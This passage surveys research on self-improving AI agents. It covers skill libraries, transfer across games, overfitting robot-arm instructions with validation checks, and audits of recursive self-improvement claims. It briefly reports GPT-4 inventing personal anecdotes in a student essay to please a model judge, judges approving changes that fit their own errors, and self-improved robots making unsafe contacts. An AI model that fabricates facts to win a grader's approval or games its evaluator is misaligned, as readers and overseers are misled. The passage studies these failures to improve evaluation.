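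Whether SkillEvolver's skills outperform human-written ones seems to depend on the model. In Zhang and colleagues' own test with Claude Opus 4.6, SkillEvolver's skills scored 56.9% and the human-written ones 43.6%. With GPT-6 Luna and different agent software, the human-written skills scored slightly higher, as the table shows.

### How far the gains travel

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used six games to measure several degrees of transfer to new work. Two games mainly require planning (a farming game and a card-based combat game), two reasoning (a minesweeper variant and Hero, a text adventure with hidden rules) and two exploration (Minecraft and a maze). Each agent practised on one game, and an improvement method revised the agent after each practice task. Of the three methods tested, ACE mainly revises a written playbook, AHE mainly revises the harness, and HyperAgents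 rewrites the agent's code.

Xu and colleagues measure progress as the share of the remaining gap that an agent closes:

gap closed = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

An agent that rises from 0.2 to 0.6 when the reference score is 1 has closed half the gap. If the agent starts close to the reference, the measure becomes very sensitive. On replayed Minecraft tasks, AHE fell from 0.90 to 0.73 and the result was −179%. Counting how many combinations of method and game improved is therefore safer than averaging the percentages:

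| Level | Test task | Combinations that improved |
|---|---|---|
| G0 | A practice task, replayed | 10 of 18 |
| G1 | New task, same game and difficulty | 16 of 18 |
| G2 | Harder task, same game | 14 of 18 |
| G3 | Different game, same main ability | 9 of 18 |
| G4 | Different game, different main ability | 5 of 8 |

Agents improved less often on tasks they had already met than on new ones, which may be because the measurements differ. G0 compares two moments during practice, while the higher levels compare the original agent with the finished one, which has had more revisions. The G4 figure covers only HyperAgents and four of the games.

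Gains on a game's easier tasks often carried over to its harder ones. HyperAgents' score on the combat game rose from 0.60 to 1.43 at the practice difficulty and from 0.23 to 1.31 on harder fights. It had written a program that compares complete battle plans and keeps the one that leaves the player healthiest, a method that works at either difficulty. Varied practice also helped. When HyperAgents practised on the same fight every time, it scored only 0.77 on new fights of the same difficulty.

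All three methods did better at minesweeper after practising on Hero, but slightly worse at Hero after practising on minesweeper. Xu and colleagues point out that some agents beat agents that had practised on the target game. This is less impressive for Hero, because practising on Hero had lowered HyperAgents' score there from 0.100 to 0.085. Minecraft and the maze had only five test tasks each, so a single task could decide whether a method counted as improving.

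#### Why the lessons stayed specific

Xu and colleagues had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the 915 separate lessons that the finished agents retained. About 80% applied only to the game in question. Broader lessons made up 8% of the lessons for AHE, 14% for ACE and 37% for HyperAgents. These shares are approximate, because in a partly assisted review of 100 classifications, people agreed with the model about scope 88% of the time.

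The way the agents practised probably explains much of this. Each revision followed an attempt at one task and used feedback on that attempt. Methods that tested alternatives did so on the same task. A lesson about which face of a Minecraft block to hit helps immediately, but a broader lesson about changing tactics after a failure has no added benefit until the agent plays another game. The lessons mostly concerned reasoning and planning, and only 11% concerned exploration. Xu and colleagues suggest that the methods fix observed problems instead of looking for alternatives. None of the 915 lessons changed the improvement process, although HyperAgents could rewrite it.

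The lessons can help somewhat on a new game even though most are specific, since a minority are general and even a narrow program may contain a useful habit. But the study doesn't trace gains on a new game to individual lessons, so it's unclear which ones carried over.

### A robot that improved in practice and got worse elsewhere

Yang and Xu (2026) found in *Grounded Recursive Self-Improvement of Robot Agents* that a reusable component can also overfit to its practice tasks. They used a simulated robot arm controlled by a frozen language model, and only the rules and facts in the model's instructions could change. The agent practised on six kinds of tabletop task, such as sorting and unstacking blocks. Yang and Xu then tested it on 11 other kinds, including building a tower and clearing an obstacle. It had to finish each task within 14 requests to the model.

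One version of the agent, in the style of Reflexion, wrote lessons from its failures and kept all of them. In the third round, its practice successes were still rising, to 15 of 24, but its score on the unfamiliar tasks halved. The lessons had become instructions for the practice tasks. One began "For swap", others gave exact heights and angles for particular scenes, and some made the robot check its grip after each grasp, which used up requests.

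#### Deciding which changes to keep

Yang and Xu's own procedure required a new rule to pass two checks. The first was a program that examined the text. Rules could not contain numbers, colours or the names of objects or tasks, and every number in a fact had to appear in a measurement that the fact cited. For instance, the robot could record how far it could reach only if it cited the tool result that showed the distance.

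Proposals that passed then went to validation on 24 tasks of the same kinds as in practice but with different scenes. The agent attempted each task three times with the old instructions and three times with the new ones. The procedure kept the new instructions only if the agent completed at least three more of the 72 attempts with them and touched the table no more often, since contact counted as unsafe.

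That is a lenient test. The outcome of a given task changed between two identical runs about a quarter of the time, so a proposal with no effect would still pass about 28% of the time. Over four such proposals, the chance of keeping at least one would be about 73%. Yang and Xu therefore used validation only to decide what to keep, and measured progress on the unfamiliar tasks, in an evaluator set and a separate final set:

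| Instructions | Evaluator successes, of 99 | Final successes, of 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 42 | 33 |
| With a human description of the robot | 48 | 43 |
| Every lesson kept | 24 | 23 |
| Checked and validated, first run | 79 | 73 |
| Checked and validated, second run | 77 | 71 |

The gains held on the final set. Yang and Xu had adjusted the procedure after seeing an earlier result from that set, so their six later runs, for which they fixed the procedure in advance, are better evidence. Four of the six gained between 25 and 48 successes on the final set, and the other two kept the original instructions. Some test tasks also resembled the practice tasks, but on the six kinds of task that combined the robot's moves in new ways, the two runs in the table gained 15 and 14 successes out of 54.

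It is less clear that validation caused the improvement. When Yang and Xu removed only the validation step, the agent still reached 70 on the evaluator set, and the difference from the full version could be noise in a single run. The version that kept every lesson also lacked the text checks, the instruction to save requests and the memory of earlier proposals, so its collapse can't be attributed to any one change.

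The robot mainly learned to use fewer requests, for example by ordering a whole pick-and-place movement at once. With a limit of 20 requests instead of 14, the gains on the evaluator set shrank from 37 and 35 successes to 20 and 15. When a different model, Qwen3.6-35B, used one set of learned instructions, its successes fell from 21 to 13. It miscalculated how low to reach and did not adopt the habit of combining movements. A harness that works for new tasks may therefore need retesting whenever its developer changes the model.

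The improved robots also made all seven unsafe contacts on unfamiliar tasks. These happened because part of the gripper sits 12 millimetres below the point whose position the tools reported. The robot couldn't measure that part, so the citation rule prevented it from adding any fact about it. Robots using the original instructions made no unsafe contacts, but they also ran out of requests more often and so had fewer chances to touch the table.

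### When a self-written library did not help

*JustRUA* (Wang, Dang and colleagues, 2026) tested a self-written skill library on robot arms controlled by GPT-6 Astra, comparing designs on 111 attempts covering 42 simulated tasks. The agent scored 38.0 out of 100 with the default harness and 37.0 with the library, while the cost of an attempt rose from $4.94 to $5.43. The library had an unfair advantage because it drew on experience of the test tasks. One point is too small a difference to show that the library did harm, but the result gives no reason to pay for it. The saved experience brought no measured benefit, as with the lemma and function libraries that other systems built but hardly reused.

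Other changes to the harness helped a great deal in the same study. Keeping every image from the current attempt and stopping each movement early had already raised the score from 29.7 to 38.0. Adding estimated depth, gripper readings and code for calculating positions brought it to 50.3. The researchers chose these changes, and none of them stores lessons from other attempts. They kept the designs that did well on the same 111 attempts, so 50.3 is partly a local score for their own search.

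### What self-improvement claims rest on

The studies above vary in how strictly they separate practice from testing, and so does the wider field. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, read 114 studies of self-improving systems. In 90 of them, the researchers described their own system as recursively self-improving, meaning roughly that its improvements help it to make further ones. Chen and colleagues distinguish claims about the finished system from claims about the process that produced it, because each needs different evidence:

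| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The final system is better | Tasks that played no part in any choice, and a grader that doesn't share the development judge's errors |
| Gains accumulate | A test after every round, on the same separate tasks |
| The process works reliably | At least two complete reruns from the start |
| The improver has become better | Old and new improvers applied to the same starting system, with equal budgets |
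| Improvement is speeding up | Repeated comparisons of that kind, with growing gains |

Of the 90 studies, 60% tested the system on tasks that had not been used to select changes, and 22% tested two or more complete reruns. In a random sample that a person coded independently, these shares were 45% and 14%. Twenty-six studies made the stronger claim that their improvement procedure had become better. Of these, 23 reported some related comparison, but only four gave the old and new procedures the same starting point and budget.

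These figures measure what studies reported, and a system may improve even if its developers never tested it properly. But they mean that many published gains could be the luck of a single run. In Yang and Xu's robot study, for example, the agent also rewrote the instructions for proposing rules. In three fresh runs of each version, the new one produced better robots every time and the old one did so once. The hundreds of attempts, taken together, favoured the new version by a wide margin. With only six runs, though, chance alone would produce a difference that large 10% to 15% of the time.

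By this standard, Skill∞'s main comparison is well designed, because the initial and refined procedures started from the same basic skills and could propose the same number of revisions. A second, independent refinement would show whether the 4.8 points depended on one lucky rewrite.

### Tasks without an automatic check

Nearly every gain in these studies relied on a program that could distinguish success from failure. Tao and colleagues limit their method to tasks with reliable automatic scores, and Peng and colleagues call open-ended, subjective tasks an unsolved challenge. Such tasks include writing essays, translations, research papers and most emails.

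An inspector can find some faults in a component without judging its output. Zhang and colleagues had a separate agent inspect each new skill for file names copied from the practice task, rules that no attempt supported and scripts that agents never ran. One of their skills gave correct instructions for planning household tasks, but its short description didn't prompt agents to open it. The agents failed every attempt until a revision changed the description, and then succeeded every time. An inspection like this would work as well for a skill about writing letters, though it could not show that the letters were good.

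Judging that requires a human reader. A model judge can check every revision, but it will approve changes that fit its own errors, and in a reusable component those errors spread to every output. The judge in the college-essay experiment favored personal anecdotes, and GPT-4 invented them for one student. A prompt that scored well with the same judge might tell the model to add a vivid story to every essay. Chen and colleagues' requirement that the grader be independent matters most here, and the evidence about self-preference suggests that a second model can only partly replace human graders.

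Human judgement is more affordable for a component than for single answers, because one test covers many later uses. If readers prefer the new prompt's essays 60% of the time, about 200 blind comparisons, each on a different topic, would give an 80% chance of detecting that preference. Few people would pay for 200 comparisons to improve one essay, but a company that uses a prompt to write thousands of letters a month could afford them before each major change. The test would need topics that nobody had used while revising the prompt, and a new set once the results had influenced another revision.

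Parts of an open-ended task may also have firm standards. A reader with the student's notes can check whether every event in the essay happened, even though nobody can write a program that recognises whether the essay is moving. For the email to Dana, a program can compare the proposed time with the calendar, which leaves only the tone to human judgement. A developer could then reject any new prompt that produces more invented facts, even if readers like the style of its output, just as Yang and Xu rejected instructions that made the robot touch the table more often.
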